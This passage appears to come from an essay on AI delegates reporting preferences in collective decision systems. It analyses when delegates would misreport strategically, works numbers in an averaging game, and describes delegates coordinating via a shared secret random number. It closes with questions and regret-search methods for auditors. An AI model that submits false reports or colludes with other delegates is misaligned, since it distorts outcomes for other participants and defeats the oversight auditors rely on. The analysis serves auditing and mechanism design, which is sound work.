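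Delegates that calculate better don't always serve the people they represent better. In an example based on the averaging game, a minority of 400 people in a population of 1,000 has a true vector 10° from the majority's. When everyone is honest, the aggregate vector points at 4°. A delegate that assumes everyone else will stay honest should report about 94°, which turns the aggregate vector as far toward 10° as one person can. If all 400 delegates do this, the aggregate vector moves past 10° to 35°. The machine then disagrees with the minority on 14 percent of all choices, compared with 3 percent under honesty. Delegates built on the same model are especially likely to make this mistake because they reason alike.

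Delegates that coordinate can avoid it. They can also randomize as a bloc by sharing one secret random number, without the trusted leader or private meeting that people would need. But if the majority and the minority use the same provider, the majority's delegates might find out or reproduce the number, and the minority would lose its protection.

If delegates could see and revise reports until a deadline, the result would depend on whose software is faster, because each group does better just after its own move in the averaging game's cycle of best replies. Sealed reports, which nobody can see until all of them are in, prevent this.

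Researchers have begun to test whether language models report truthfully when truth is the best strategy. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 models bid in more than 1,000 auctions. The models came closer to the theoretical prediction in auctions that make it obvious at every step that honest behavior is best. Prompts that explained how to think about changing one's bid also brought them much closer. So a delegate may not report honestly, even under a strategyproof rule, if it doesn't recognize that honesty is best.

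Neither the auction experiment nor Han and colleagues' simulations establish how often an AI delegate would misreport in a dispute about values. The auction experiment tested bids rather than votes, and it used GPT-4, which is far less capable than today's models. The simulations used AI agents as voters, but measured whether the group made the right decision. A direct test could give delegates the ideal budgets from the Karlsruhe experiment and compare their reports with the students'.

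A delegate's behavior also depends on how its developer trained it. OpenAI's March 2026 description of its Model Spec treats truthfulness as a default that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, lists faithfulness to human intent among five core values. A person who says "get me the best result" may want the delegate to submit a false ballot, while one who says "tell them what I think" does not. If some delegates exaggerate and others refuse to, people's influence will depend partly on which product they use.

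### Questions for an auditor

An auditor can put these questions to any consultation, mediator or system of delegates:

1. Who can change the result? The players may include staff who moderate statements, merge them or approve the final rules, as well as participants.
2. What can each player report, and how often? Extra accounts, repeated statements and longer texts may all add influence.
3. Can an outsider recompute the result from the reports? Huang and colleagues published their data and code, so an auditor can change some votes and see which statements would get in. Nobody can do this for a decision that staff make in a private review.
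4. What do players know about the rule and about each other? If only insiders know the rule, only they can calculate a best response.
5. Can anyone revise a report after seeing the others? If so, the auditor should work out who benefits from moving last.
6. Who can act together? This includes delegates that share a model, a provider or a source of random numbers.
7. What does each player want from the result? Someone who wants to win as many disputes as possible may report differently from someone who cares about one rule.
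8. How much could a player gain by misreporting when the others are honest? A small gain may not be worth the effort, unless delegates make the effort negligible.
9. If everyone reports strategically, is there a pure-strategy equilibrium, and what does each group get there? If there is none, the auditor should ask who is able to randomize in secret, and whether the system acts on each round separately or pools the rounds.

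Regret, a measure used by researchers who design auctions with neural networks, could help answer the eighth question. An and Du define it as the most a participant could gain by misreporting while the others' reports stay fixed. An auditor of the Habermas Machine could take a real discussion, replace one person's opinion with many alternatives written by a language model, and ask that person whether they prefer any of the resulting statements to the original. The same kind of search can test whether the reports people actually made are a pure-strategy equilibrium.

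An and Du warn that a weak search underestimates regret, which can make an unsafe rule look safe. Suppose, in the averaging game, that the minority is 40 percent of the population, its true vector is at 170°, and the majority reports −29.8°. If the minority is honest, the machine agrees with it on 28 percent of choices. If it reports −161.6° instead, agreement rises to 34 percent. But a search that starts from a report of 90° and improves it in small steps stops at 102°, where agreement is only 12 percent. An auditor who relied on that search would wrongly conclude that honesty is best.

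Searching from many starting points reduces this risk. An and Du also describe methods that can prove a limit on regret, though so far only in restricted settings. Without such a proof, the auditor has to search at least as thoroughly as the participants' own delegates will.
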